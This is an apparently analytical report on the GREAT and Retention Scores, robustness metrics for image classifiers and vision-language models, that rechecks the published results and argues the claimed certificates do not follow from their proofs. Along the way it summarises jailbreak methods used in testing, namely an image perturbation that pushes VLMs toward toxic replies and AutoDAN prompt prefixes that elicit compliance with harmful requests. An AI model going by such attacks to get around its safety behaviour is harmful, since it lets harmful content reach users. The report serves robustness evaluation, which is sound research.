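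An L2 radius of 24.3, which would rule out Li and colleagues' attack, would require s to be about 7.6 even if all 10,000 copies agreed. That is more than seven times the range from black to white, and no model could recognize anything in an image with that much noise.

The problem grows with resolution, because doubling an image's height and width halves the L-infinity radius at a fixed L2 radius. A larger image of the same scene may tolerate more noise, since averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise, and this could offset the loss. But if the task depends on fine detail, such as small print in a photograph, averaging also removes that detail.

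## The GREAT and Retention Scores: how they are computed and what they measured

Unlike randomized smoothing, the Retention Score adds no noise to the image, and Li and colleagues claim that its theorem gives a radius for the VLM itself. They adapted it from their GREAT Score, a robustness measure for image classifiers that they presented at NeurIPS 2024.

### Scoring a classifier on generated images

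The GREAT Score is a single number for a whole classifier. Li and colleagues define a classifier's global robustness as the average minimum adversarial perturbation over all the images it might receive. An image that the classifier misclassifies without any attack counts as zero.

Nobody knows the distribution of all such images, so a generative model stands in for it. This is a network G that turns a list of Gaussian random numbers z into an image G(z). For each generated image with correct class c, the classifier returns a score between 0 and 1 for every class, and the local score is

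g = √(π/2) · max(f_c − highest score of any other class, 0).

The GREAT Score is the average of g over the generated images. If the correct class scores 0.8 and the runner-up scores 0.3, g is √(π/2) × 0.5, or about 0.63. For any image, g is at most √(π/2), or about 1.253. This factor is 1 divided by √(2/π), the Lipschitz constant derived earlier for Gaussian noise with s = 1.

Li and colleagues claim that the average is a certified lower bound on global robustness for the generator's images, and that each g is a certified radius for its image. The calculation needs only one run of the classifier per image and no gradients, so it works for online services that return only class probabilities.

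A second theorem covers the sampling error. To come within ε of the true average with probability 1 − δ, it requires

n ≥ 32e · log(2/δ) / ε²

images. They used 500. At 95% confidence, the theorem then allows an error of 0.80 in an average margin that itself lies between 0 and 1. This is far too cautious, since Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.06, or about 0.08 in units of the GREAT Score. So 500 images do give a fairly precise average.

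### Seventeen robust classifiers

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Li and colleagues took 17 CIFAR-10 classifiers from its L2 ranking, where the attack may move each image by up to 0.5. They included only models with some accuracy left under attack, so the test covers no undefended network. For comparison, they also ran the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack on the generated images. Five of the 17 show the range of results:

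| Model | Accuracy on RobustBench | GREAT Score | After calibration | Average CW distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi, extra data | 82.3% | 0.507 | 1.216 | 1.859 |
| Augustin, wide network | 76.3% | 0.583 | 1.206 | 1.332 |
| Gowal | 74.5% | 0.124 | 1.116 | 1.253 |
| Augustin, 2020 | 72.9% | 0.569 | 1.199 | 1.285 |
| Ding | 66.1% | 0.112 | 0.909 | 1.095 |

For all 17 models, the average score was below the average distance at which the CW attack succeeded, as a lower bound should be. Before calibration, it was between 9% and 44% of that distance. An average can hide individual failures, so Li and colleagues also compared 20 images on one model and found that the score was below the attack's distance for each image.

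The score works less well for comparing models. Gowal's model and Augustin's 2020 model fail at nearly the same average distance, yet one scores more than four times as high as the other. Over all 17 models, Li and colleagues report a Spearman rank correlation of 0.66 between the GREAT Score and the RobustBench ranking, where 1 means identical orders, 0 unrelated ones and −1 opposite ones. Recomputing it from the printed scores gives 0.62. The same calculation gives a correlation of only 0.38 between the GREAT Score and the CW distances on the same images.

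Calibration raises the scores' correlation with RobustBench to 0.90. Li and colleagues pass the classifier's raw outputs through a sigmoid and then through a softmax with an adjustable temperature, and search for the temperature at which the scores best match the ranking by CW distance.

That figure needs two qualifications. The search uses attack results on the same models, so the calibrated score is no longer independent of attacks, and the user has to run them. Li and colleagues also tried four ways of arranging the output layer and kept the best. With softmax alone, the correlation with RobustBench was −0.50 even at the best temperature, so the ranking depends heavily on a choice unrelated to the models' robustness.

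Calibration also raises the scores themselves, from 0.507 to 1.216 for the first model in the table. It doesn't change the order of the classes for any image, so the classifier makes the same decisions and has the same minimum adversarial perturbations.

### ImageNet and the choice of generator

The ImageNet test covered only five models. RobustBench had no L2 ranking for ImageNet, so Li and colleagues compared their L2 score with an L-infinity ranking. In the text, they report a rank correlation with RobustBench of 0.8 for the GREAT Score and 0.6 for AutoAttack on generated images, but the table caption has 0.9 and 0.872. The table's rows yield 0.8 and 0.6, so the text is right. The rows also yield 0.9 between the GREAT Score and AutoAttack on the generated images, which may be where the caption's first figure comes from. Five models in random order would reach a correlation of 0.8 or more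 about 7% of the time.

The images came from generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce pictures that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. These pictures seem to be easier to classify than real photographs. When Li and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 calculation with 500 real test images, the score fell for 15 of the 17 models and stayed the same for the other two. One model's score dropped from 0.424 to 0.344. A GREAT Score therefore depends on both the classifier and the generator, and comparisons are fair only if every model is scored with the same generator. In a test of six generators, those with more realistic images gave rankings closer to RobustBench's.

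The score's main practical advantage is speed. On one graphics card, computing the score took between 0.007 and 0.038 seconds per image, compared with 3.6 to 61 seconds for AutoAttack. Li and colleagues say this is 800 to 2,000 times faster, but their reported times give ratios from about 450 to 1,800.

The GREAT Score paper also scored six online services that guess a person's gender from a photograph. All six scored lower on generated faces with eyeglasses than without. For one service, DeepFace, the paper checked this result with an attack that needs only the service's answers. Accuracy under attack was 65.8% with eyeglasses and 89.0% without, and the GREAT Scores were 0.763 and 0.969, respectively. The Retention Score makes the same kind of audit possible for closed VLMs.

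### From class scores to written replies

The image version of the Retention Score, Retention-I, starts with an image I and a list of m prompts. Li and colleagues compute it as follows:

1. Draw a list z of Gaussian random numbers and let a diffusion model, which makes images by gradually removing noise, generate a variant of I from it.
2. Give the variant to the VLM with each of the m prompts and collect the replies.
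3. Let the judge assign every reply a non-toxic probability and a toxic probability, which add up to 1.
4. Subtract the toxic probability from the non-toxic one, replace a negative result with zero, and multiply by √(π/2).
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 for n variants and average all m × n results.

Suppose there are two variants and two prompts, and the four replies have non-toxic probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.95 and 0.4. The margins are 0.8, 0.4, 0.9 and −0.2. The last counts as zero, so the average is 0.525 and the Retention-I score is 0.66. A toxic reply therefore lowers the score no more than a reply with a non-toxic probability of 0.5.

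The theorem turns this average into a radius. Take any prompt T in the list for which the judge considers the reply to the original image non-toxic, or at worst borderline. Write M(I, T) for the non-toxic probability and R for the Retention-I score. As n grows without limit, Li and colleagues claim that, with probability 1,

M(I + δ, T) ≥ 0.5 for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R.

All the prompts share one radius, although R is an average over prompts. A prompt whose reply barely passes the judge gets the same radius as one with a large margin.

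### Three open models under attack

Li and colleagues tested MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA, three open models from 2023, each built on a language model with 13 billion parameters. They prompted the models with 50 sentence beginnings from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text fragments that tend to draw toxic continuations, and used the Perspective API to judge the outputs.

Stable Diffusion, an image generator, made 50 face images for each of four groups from short descriptions such as "a natural and professional photograph of a woman's detailed face". Each group's score is therefore an average over different invented people, whereas the theorem concerns variants of one given image.

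To check the scores, they ran an attack that Qi and colleagues published in 2023. It adjusts an image to make the model more likely to write a set of harmful sentences. They measured the share of toxic replies to the attacked images. Each cell below gives the Retention-I score and the attack success rate.

| Faces | MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 0.612, 40.9% | 0.504, 49.7% | 0.287, 58.9% |
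| Old | 0.592, 43.3% | 0.565, 47.8% | 0.264, 64.7% |
| Women | 0.562, 42.1% | 0.486, 52.0% | 0.226, 57.7% |
| Men | 0.544, 42.6% | 0.497, 50.4% | 0.197, 52.2% |
| Average | 0.577, 42.5% | 0.513, 50.0% | 0.243, 58.4% |

(The four MiniGPT-4 success rates actually average 42.2%.)

Among the three models, those with higher average scores had lower attack success rates. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the score is accurate. But three models can be ranked in only six ways, so an arbitrary score would match the ranking by attack success rate one time in six.

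A further check, comparing the groups within each model, gives mixed results. For InstructBLIP, the four groups rank exactly as the score predicts. For MiniGPT-4 the agreement is weak, with a rank correlation of 0.4. For LLaVA the order is nearly reversed. Faces of men had LLaVA's lowest score, which should mean the highest risk, but the attack succeeded least often on them. The differences between groups are often small, so some of these results may be noise.

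Another explanation for the agreement between models is that LLaVA's ordinary replies to these prompts were evidently more toxic than MiniGPT-4's, which has little to do with robustness. Dividing LLaVA's score by √(π/2) gives an average margin of only 0.19 on unattacked faces, compared with 0.46 for MiniGPT-4. A model with more toxic ordinary replies would also produce more toxic replies to attacked images, even if the attack had no effect. Separating this explanation from robustness would require the share of toxic replies to the unattacked faces, which Li and colleagues don't report.

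The attack can't test the certified radius either, because it allows L2 changes of up to 24.3, about 42 times MiniGPT-4's average score. A search for a counterexample would have to restrict the attack to L2 changes smaller than the score.

### GPT-4V and Gemini

Because the Retention Score uses only a model's replies, Li and colleagues could also apply it to two commercial services, OpenAI's GPT-4V and Google's Gemini Pro Vision. Gemini let users choose how much harmful content to block, and Li and colleagues tested four settings with 100 faces per group and 20 prompts.

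| System | Average Retention-I | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, blocking none | 0.247 | 20% |
| Gemini, blocking few | 1.193 | 95% |
| GPT-4V | 1.206 | 96% |
| Gemini, blocking some | 1.238 | 99% |
| Gemini, blocking most | 1.245 | 99% |

When Gemini blocked a prompt, it returned an error message with a reason instead of a reply. Li and colleagues counted this as zero toxicity, so every blocked prompt earned the maximum score of 1.253. Blocked prompts presumably account for most of the jump between "none" and "few". Scoring them this way is reasonable from a user's point of view, because a blocked reply harms nobody. But the scores then reflect how often the filter blocks prompts with ordinary images, and they are little evidence of whether an attacker could change the image so that the filter lets a harmful reply through.

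By Li and colleagues' own figures, GPT-4V's robustness lies between Gemini's "few" and "some" blocking settings, not between "some" and "most" as they write. All the systems except Gemini without blocking are within 5% of the maximum, so the score hardly distinguishes them. Li and colleagues report no attack on either service, so nothing independent confirms this ranking.

### The text version

Words can't change by arbitrarily small amounts, so Retention-T, the score for attacks on the prompt, uses the encoder-decoder language model BART to convert the prompt into a vector and back into text. The claimed radius is a distance between such vectors and has no fixed relation to the number of words an attacker changes. Li and colleagues concede that a certificate measured in changed words would be more valuable.

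The method uses paraphrases in place of image variants. A text diffusion model rewrote each of 20 harmful requests 50 times. Some of the results are barely English, such as "Can we hack into secure government". A Llama chat model with 70 billion parameters then rated each reply from 1 to 5. Li and colleagues don't explain how they converted this rating into two probabilities.

For the attack, they used AutoDAN, which evolves text to put before the request so that the model is more likely to comply. They counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of about 30 typical refusal phrases, such as "I cannot". A useless reply can therefore count as a success.

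They also tested how much a model's image input affects its resistance to text attacks. They gave each VLM an image of pure noise with the text, and compared the VLM with its underlying language model, which received only the text. They report only the differences, and the last two columns below are calculated from those.

| Model | Retention-T | Attack success | Language model alone: Retention-T | Attack success |
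|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.342 | 9.4% | 0.429 | 1.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.207 | 46.1% | 0.209 | 46.3% |
| InstructBLIP | 0.164 | 84.5% | 0.330 | 28.6% |

The three VLMs are again in the order that their scores predict, which alone is weak evidence, as it was for images. Adding the language models strengthens it, because all six systems are in the predicted order apart from a near-tie between the two versions of MiniGPT-4. The six cases aren't independent, since each VLM contains a version of one of the language models. Still, Retention-T matches the attack results better than Retention-I does.

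LLaVA was the most resistant to text attacks and the least resistant to image attacks, so neither score can replace the other. Adding the image input raised InstructBLIP's attack success rate by 56 percentage points, the largest increase, and barely raised MiniGPT-4's. Li and colleagues suggest that architecture explains the difference. MiniGPT-4 leaves its language model unchanged and trains only a layer that connects the image encoder to it. In InstructBLIP, the user's instruction also passes through the module that extracts image features, and LLaVA's training changed the language model itself. This explanation remains a guess because the comparison includes only one model of each kind.

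### Running time

The VLM has to write one reply per prompt for each variant. The total times on four A800 graphics cards were as follows.

| Model | Retention-I | Image attack | Retention-T | Text attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 43 min | 507 min | 1,482 min | 2,928 min |
| InstructBLIP | 106 min | 493 min | 1,511 min | 2,961 min |
| LLaVA | 33 min | 1,005 min | 1,449 min | 2,925 min |

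Retention-I was 5 to 31 times faster than the attack, but Retention-T was only about twice as fast and still took a full day. These speedups are much smaller than the GREAT Score's because writing and judging a reply takes far longer than classifying a small image.

### GRE Score for language models

*GRE Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2026) applies the same idea to text-only language models. It generates synthetic prompts and measures the margin between refusing and complying instead of the margin between non-toxic and toxic. It, too, calls the result a robustness certificate.

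The paper scored eight language models in five areas, including ethics, safety and misuse. Its ranking was consistent with that of TrustLLM, an existing attack-based benchmark, and took one-fifth to one-eighth of the time to calculate. Agreement across eight models is stronger evidence for a ranking than agreement across three. Larger models didn't always score higher, and all eight did worse on robustness and privacy than in the other areas. The paper appeared in July 2026, but the NeurIPS website already listed *GRE Score* in 2024, with an almost identical abstract and the same number of models, so the results probably describe models of that time.

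## Whether the Retention Score is a guarantee

The proof behind the Retention Score doesn't establish the claimed radius. Simple examples satisfy the theorem's conditions but violate its conclusion. The GREAT Score's proof contains the same main error, and figures in the GREAT Score paper contradict its claim about single images. The analysis below is this report's own, because nobody seems to have published these objections, although reviewers may have raised some of them. On their project page, Li and colleagues still present the Retention Score as a proven certificate and give no correction.

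Cullen, Montague and colleagues warn in *Position* that, for certified defences in general, users' expectations of "guaranteed" robustness can themselves create security risks.

### Noise in the generator, perturbation in the pixels

For a fixed prompt T, write h(x) for the clipped margin at image x:

h(x) = max(2M(x, T) − 1, 0),

where M is the non-toxic probability. The Retention-I score for this prompt is √(π/2) times the average of h(G(z|I)) over the generator's random input z.

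The proof relies on the smoothing lemma from randomized smoothing. If k is any function with values between 0 and 1, then its noisy average E[k(u + z)] changes by at most √(2/π) · ‖u‖₂ when its input moves from 0 to u. (Half that constant would do for such a function, so this part is safe.) To apply the lemma to generated images, one has to set k(z) = h(G(z|I)). The result is

|E[h(G(z + u|I))] − E[h(G(z|I))]| ≤ √(2/π) · ‖u‖₂.

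Here u shifts the random numbers that enter the generator. The attacker, however, adds δ to the finished image, so the theorem requires a different inequality:

|E[h(G(z|I) + δ)] − E[h(G(z|I))]| ≤ √(2/π) · ‖δ‖₂.

The lemma doesn't imply this. *Retention Score* introduces its version of the second inequality with the word "suppose" and never derives it. In its proof, *GREAT Score* correctly writes the average as a smoothed function of the generator's input, but then adds δ outside the generator.

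The standard version of Stable Diffusion turns 16,384 random numbers into an image with 786,432 values, so most pixel perturbations don't correspond to any shift of those random numbers.

The step is valid if the generator adds noise to the pixels, so that G(z|I) = I + sz. Adding δ to the image then has the same effect as shifting z by δ/s, and the average clipped margin stays positive for perturbations shorter than s times the score. This distance matches the claimed one when s = 1 but is a hundred times smaller when s = 0.01. The formula for the Retention Score doesn't account for this difference because it doesn't contain s.

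### Generators that break the theorem

If s shrinks to zero, the generator returns the original image for every z, so averaging over its outputs smooths nothing. Suppose one colour value in the image is 0.500, and the judge's non-toxic probability is 0.9 when that value is below 0.501 and 0.1 otherwise. Every variant then has a margin of 0.8, so the score is 1.00. But increasing the colour value by 0.001, a thousandth of the supposedly certified distance, makes the reply harmful. Replacing the jump with a steep, smooth slope makes the example differentiable and barely changes the numbers.

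Real generators produce varied images, but variety alone doesn't fix the proof. Suppose an image has only two values, and the generator varies the first between 0 and 1 while keeping the second at 0.5. The VLM gives a harmless reply if the second value is within 0.001 of 0.5 and a harmful one otherwise. Every variant then has a margin of 1, and the score reaches its maximum of 1.25. Yet adding 0.002 to the second value makes every reply harmful.

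Real image generators resemble this example. They make each image from fewer random numbers than the image has pixel values, so their outputs lie on a thin surface in the space of all images. Pixel attacks can move an image off that surface, where a model may behave differently. Testing the model on generated variants doesn't measure its behaviour there.

The theorem also concerns the reply to the original image I, which need not be among the variants. A model could answer every variant safely and still give harmful replies to images very close to I. Randomized smoothing has a similar limit because its certificate covers only the smoothed model, but Li and colleagues state their theorem for the original VLM.

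The text version repeats the error. The noise enters the paraphrasing model, but the perturbation is added to the vector that BART computes from the finished paraphrase. Because paraphrases are discrete, their vectors are separate points, and averaging over them doesn't smooth out the jumps around them. The text proof also drops the gradient lemma's convexity condition. It takes the largest gradient only over vectors of actual texts, although the straight line between two of these vectors passes through points that don't correspond to any text.

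### An average doesn't protect each prompt

Even if smoothing worked perfectly, the proof would give each prompt a distance based on that prompt's own average margin, but the theorem gives every prompt the distance based on the average margin over all prompts.

A radius shared by several prompts has to be the smallest of their individual radii, but the Retention Score is computed from their average margin. If one prompt has a margin of 1 and another has a margin of 0, the average is 0.5 and the score is 0.63, but the shared radius is zero. The second prompt meets the theorem's condition because its non-toxic probability is exactly 0.5, but an arbitrarily small perturbation may push that probability below 0.5. With 49 prompts at margin 1 and one at margin 0, the score rises to 1.23, but the shared radius is still zero.

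The GREAT Score's guarantee is weaker, covering only the average score, which is supposed to be at most the average minimum adversarial perturbation. But its proof adds the same δ to every generated image, whereas an attacker can choose a different perturbation for each one. Suppose image A changes class if its brightness rises by 0.1, and image B if its brightness falls by 0.1. No single change of brightness fools the classifier on both, so the average clipped margin can stay positive however far the brightness moves in either direction, even though each image has an adversarial example at 0.1. With confident predictions, the GREAT Score would be close to 1.25, more than twelve times the true average minimum perturbation.

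### Clipping hides harmful replies

The proof stops once it has shown that the average clipped margin is positive. Clipping sets every negative margin to zero, so a single barely non-toxic reply keeps this average positive. For example, if nine of ten variants get replies that are certainly toxic (margin −1) and the tenth gets a reply with a 0.55 probability of being non-toxic (margin 0.1), the clipped average is 0.01. Without clipping, it would be −0.89.

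Clipping also inflates the score when the VLM samples its words at random. Suppose half the possible replies to an image are certainly non-toxic and half are certainly toxic. The average non-toxic probability is then 0.5, which leaves no margin. But if each reply is clipped separately before averaging, the score is 0.63.

*Retention Score* also has a slip in its final step, where it describes the clipped score as probably zero for perturbations below the threshold, the opposite of what the theorem needs.

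### The score of a single image

Li and colleagues also claim that the GREAT Score formula gives a certified radius for each generated image. However, the constant √(2/π) came from averaging, which this per-image claim removes. Multiplying one image's margin by √(π/2) amounts to assuming that the classifier's own margin has a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.80, which the theorem does not require.

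With two classes, the softmax probabilities depend only on the gap between the two logits. Multiplying both logits by the same positive number changes the probabilities but not which class has the higher probability, and this holds for every image.

| Gap between the logits | Probability of the winning class | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 20 | above 0.999 | 1.25 |

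All three rows describe the same decision boundary and therefore the same minimum adversarial perturbation. If that distance is 0.5, the last two scores are false certificates. A valid gradient-norm certificate avoids this problem because rescaling the output also changes its Lipschitz constant.

Enough sharpening brings the score of every correctly classified image arbitrarily close to 1.25. If the claim were true, no perturbation shorter than 1.25 could fool any classifier on an image it classifies correctly. Sharpening also makes the average score approach 1.25 times the classifier's ordinary accuracy, which does not measure robustness.

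The same applies to the judge in the Retention Score. A judge that gives every harmless reply a non-toxic probability of 0.6 yields a score of 0.25, while one that gives 0.99 yields 1.23. The attacker's task is identical in both cases as long as the two judges put the same replies above 0.5.

### A contradiction in the published results

The calibration in the GREAT Score paper is a sharpening of this kind. It raised the score of Rebuffi's model with extra data from 0.507 to 1.216, which Li and colleagues count as an improvement because it brings the score closer to the average distance at which the CW attack succeeded.

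The Retention Score paper's own AutoAttack results show that many of the calibrated scores can't be certified radii. No image can score more than 1.253, so with an average of 1.216, at most about 5% of the images can score 0.5 or less. If the scores were certified radii, at least 95% of the generated images would therefore have a certified radius above 0.5. But AutoAttack, which could move each image by at most 0.5, left only 87.2% of them correctly classified. So at least 7.8% of the images, or about 39 out of 500, scored above 0.5 but had an adversarial example within 0.5.

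This calculation assumes both results come from the same 500 images, or at least from samples with similar proportions. It gives a contradiction of several percentage points for at least eight other models in the table.

The comparison of averages hides these failures. The average CW distance for Rebuffi's model is 1.859, above 1.216, because many images withstand much larger perturbations. Twelve of the 17 models had an average CW distance above 1.253, the largest score the formula can produce, so their average scores would have passed the test whatever probabilities the classifier returned.

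Li and colleagues left out undefended classifiers, which would have been a harder test. In the CLEVER experiments of Weng and colleagues, the CW attack fooled an undefended seven-layer CIFAR-10 network at an average distance of 0.372, even though it had to make the network predict a randomly chosen class. If such a network classified 80% of the images correctly, sharpening its output would raise its GREAT Score towards 1.00, nearly three times the average distance at which the attack succeeded.

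A 2022 workshop version of the GREAT Score paper reports average CW distances between 0.55 and 0.65 for the same 17 models, again on 500 generated images. The later paper reports distances between 1.08 and 1.94. The calibrated scores, which are supposed to be lower bounds on the average, range from 0.909 to 1.216. If the earlier distances are right, all 17 scores exceed an upper bound on that average, so none of them can be a lower bound.

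The attack settings differ (100 steps with a learning rate of 0.01 in 2022, 200 steps with a rate of 0.005 later), but a successful attack is valid under either. The earlier averages might have included failed attacks or used another pixel scale, so they are weaker evidence than the AutoAttack results. Even the uncalibrated scores passed only narrowly in 2022, when one model scored 0.569 with a CW distance of 0.57.

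### Differentiability, sample size and the judge

The gradient lemma in *Retention Score* assumes that the judge's probability is a continuously differentiable function of the pixels. A VLM that always picks the most probable token violates this assumption. But the smoothing lemma allows discontinuous functions, so a proof based on valid smoothing could leave out the gradient lemma.

The theorem also requires infinitely many variants. Li and colleagues cite the central limit theorem to show that the average converges, but they need the law of large numbers. They used 50 images per group of faces, so by Hoeffding's inequality, at 99.9% confidence, the true score could be up to 0.33 lower than the measured one. That would reduce MiniGPT-4's score for young faces from 0.612 to 0.28, and all four of LLaVA's scores to zero. More images would make the estimate precise enough, and the GREAT Score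 paper already includes a theorem on sampling error, but the score still wouldn't be a guarantee if the average isn't a radius.

Even a correct proof would not remove the judge's errors. For the text experiments, Li and colleagues switched to a Llama model as judge because they considered the Perspective API "suboptimal" for harmful instructions. They kept the Perspective API for the image experiments, although it may not rate polite instructions for a burglary as toxic.

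### How small the claimed distances are

Even if the Retention Score were a valid radius, it would tell us little about the attack that Li and colleagues ran. The maximum possible score is 1.253. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image, changes each value by 0.0032, or 0.82 of one step on the 256-level brightness scale. The attack's L2 limit is about 24.3, which is 19 times the maximum score.

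Stored images usually change only in whole steps, so one can also count how many of the 150,528 values may change by a single step within each distance:

| Distance | L2 size | Values that can change by one step |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, average score | 0.243 | about 3,900 (2.6%) |
| InstructBLIP, average score | 0.513 | about 17,100 (11%) |
| MiniGPT-4, average score | 0.577 | about 21,700 (14%) |
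| Maximum possible score | 1.253 | about 102,000 (68%) |

The variants that determine the score are much further away. Two images that differ by 0.1 per value, a small difference for two separately generated faces, are 38.8 apart in L2. CLEVER's samples are also too far away, but CLEVER at least measures the function's slope there. The Retention Score uses only the judge's verdicts on the variants and contains no information about the slope anywhere.

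### The case for a ranking statistic

Despite these objections, the scores can still be useful for comparing models. Among classifiers whose margins are about equally steep, those with larger margins are often harder to fool. The scores also take little computation, even for closed services.

Attack results aren't a perfect reference either. Li and colleagues repeatedly ranked ImageNet models by their accuracy under AutoAttack on 10,000 randomly chosen images. The average rank correlation with the ranking on all 50,000 test images was 0.907. On CIFAR-10, changing the attack's limit from 0.3 to 0.7 altered the ranking slightly (correlation 0.95). The correlation between the RobustBench ranking and AutoAttack's ranking on generated images was only 0.73. On the GREAT Score project page, Li and colleagues therefore call their score and AutoAttack "complementary" metrics that needn't match perfectly.

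This is a reasonable defence of the score as a statistic, but it doesn't support the theorem, since a number can rank models well without bounding any distance. The ranking must also be shown to hold for models with very different slopes. Ordinary training often produces confident but fragile classifiers, so an undefended network could well score higher than every robust one, and the published experiments can't rule this out.

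For VLMs, the safest use of the Retention Score is to compare versions of one model with the same judge, prompts and generated images. If a new version's Retention-I score drops sharply, its ordinary replies have become more toxic on average, or at least the judge classifies them as harmless with less confidence. This comparison is useful before a release and takes far less computation than a full attack, but an attack is still needed to find out whether the new version is also easier to attack.

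### Repairing the guarantee

A valid certificate needs the noise where the attacker acts, in the pixels. The following changes would turn the Retention-I score into one:

1. Replace the generated variants with noisy copies I + sz, where z has one Gaussian number per pixel value.
2. For each prompt, average the signed margin 2M − 1 over the copies, without clipping negative values.
3. Subtract an allowance for sampling error.
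4. Multiply the result by s√(π/2) to get that prompt's radius.
5. Use the smallest radius as the common one for all the prompts.

Step 4 divides the average by √(2/π)/s, the Lipschitz constant for functions with values between −1 and 1. Within the resulting radius, the average non-toxic probability over noisy copies stays above 0.5 for every prompt. This holds for any generator, any network and any way of choosing tokens.

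For example, take s = 0.5 and two prompts with average margins of 0.8 and 0.2. Their radii are 0.50 and 0.13, so the common radius is 0.13. Averaging the margins first, as the Retention Score does, would give a radius of 0.31, but the second prompt has guaranteed protection only up to 0.13. With 10,000 copies and 99.9% confidence per prompt, the sampling allowance is 0.037. Subtracting it from each margin lowers the radii to 0.48 and 0.10.

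Cohen's formula gives a larger radius for confident results if one counts harmless verdicts instead of averaging probabilities. Seferis and colleagues already certify written replies this way.

One could instead keep the generator and restate the theorem in terms of its random input. With the signed margin, the smoothing lemma limits how much a shift of that input can change the average reply. But the largest possible radius is 1.25, about 1% of the typical norm of Stable Diffusion's random input, which is a vector of 16,384 numbers with a typical norm of 128. The guarantee would also cover only attackers who work through the generator, while actual attackers edit the pixels.

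The pixel-noise version is much less appealing than the original. The factor √(π/2) in the Retention Score corresponds to noise with s = 1, as large as the whole range from black to white, and no VLM could sensibly describe such an image. At s = 0.5, the radius in step 4 can't exceed 0.63. Testing 50 prompts on 10,000 noisy copies takes 500,000 replies for one image, 200 times the 2,500 that Li and colleagues collected for a whole group of faces.

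The repaired score also couldn't certify a closed service from outside. An auditor could send noisy images to GPT-4V and calculate a radius from its replies, but that radius would apply only if OpenAI ran the same smoothing for every user.
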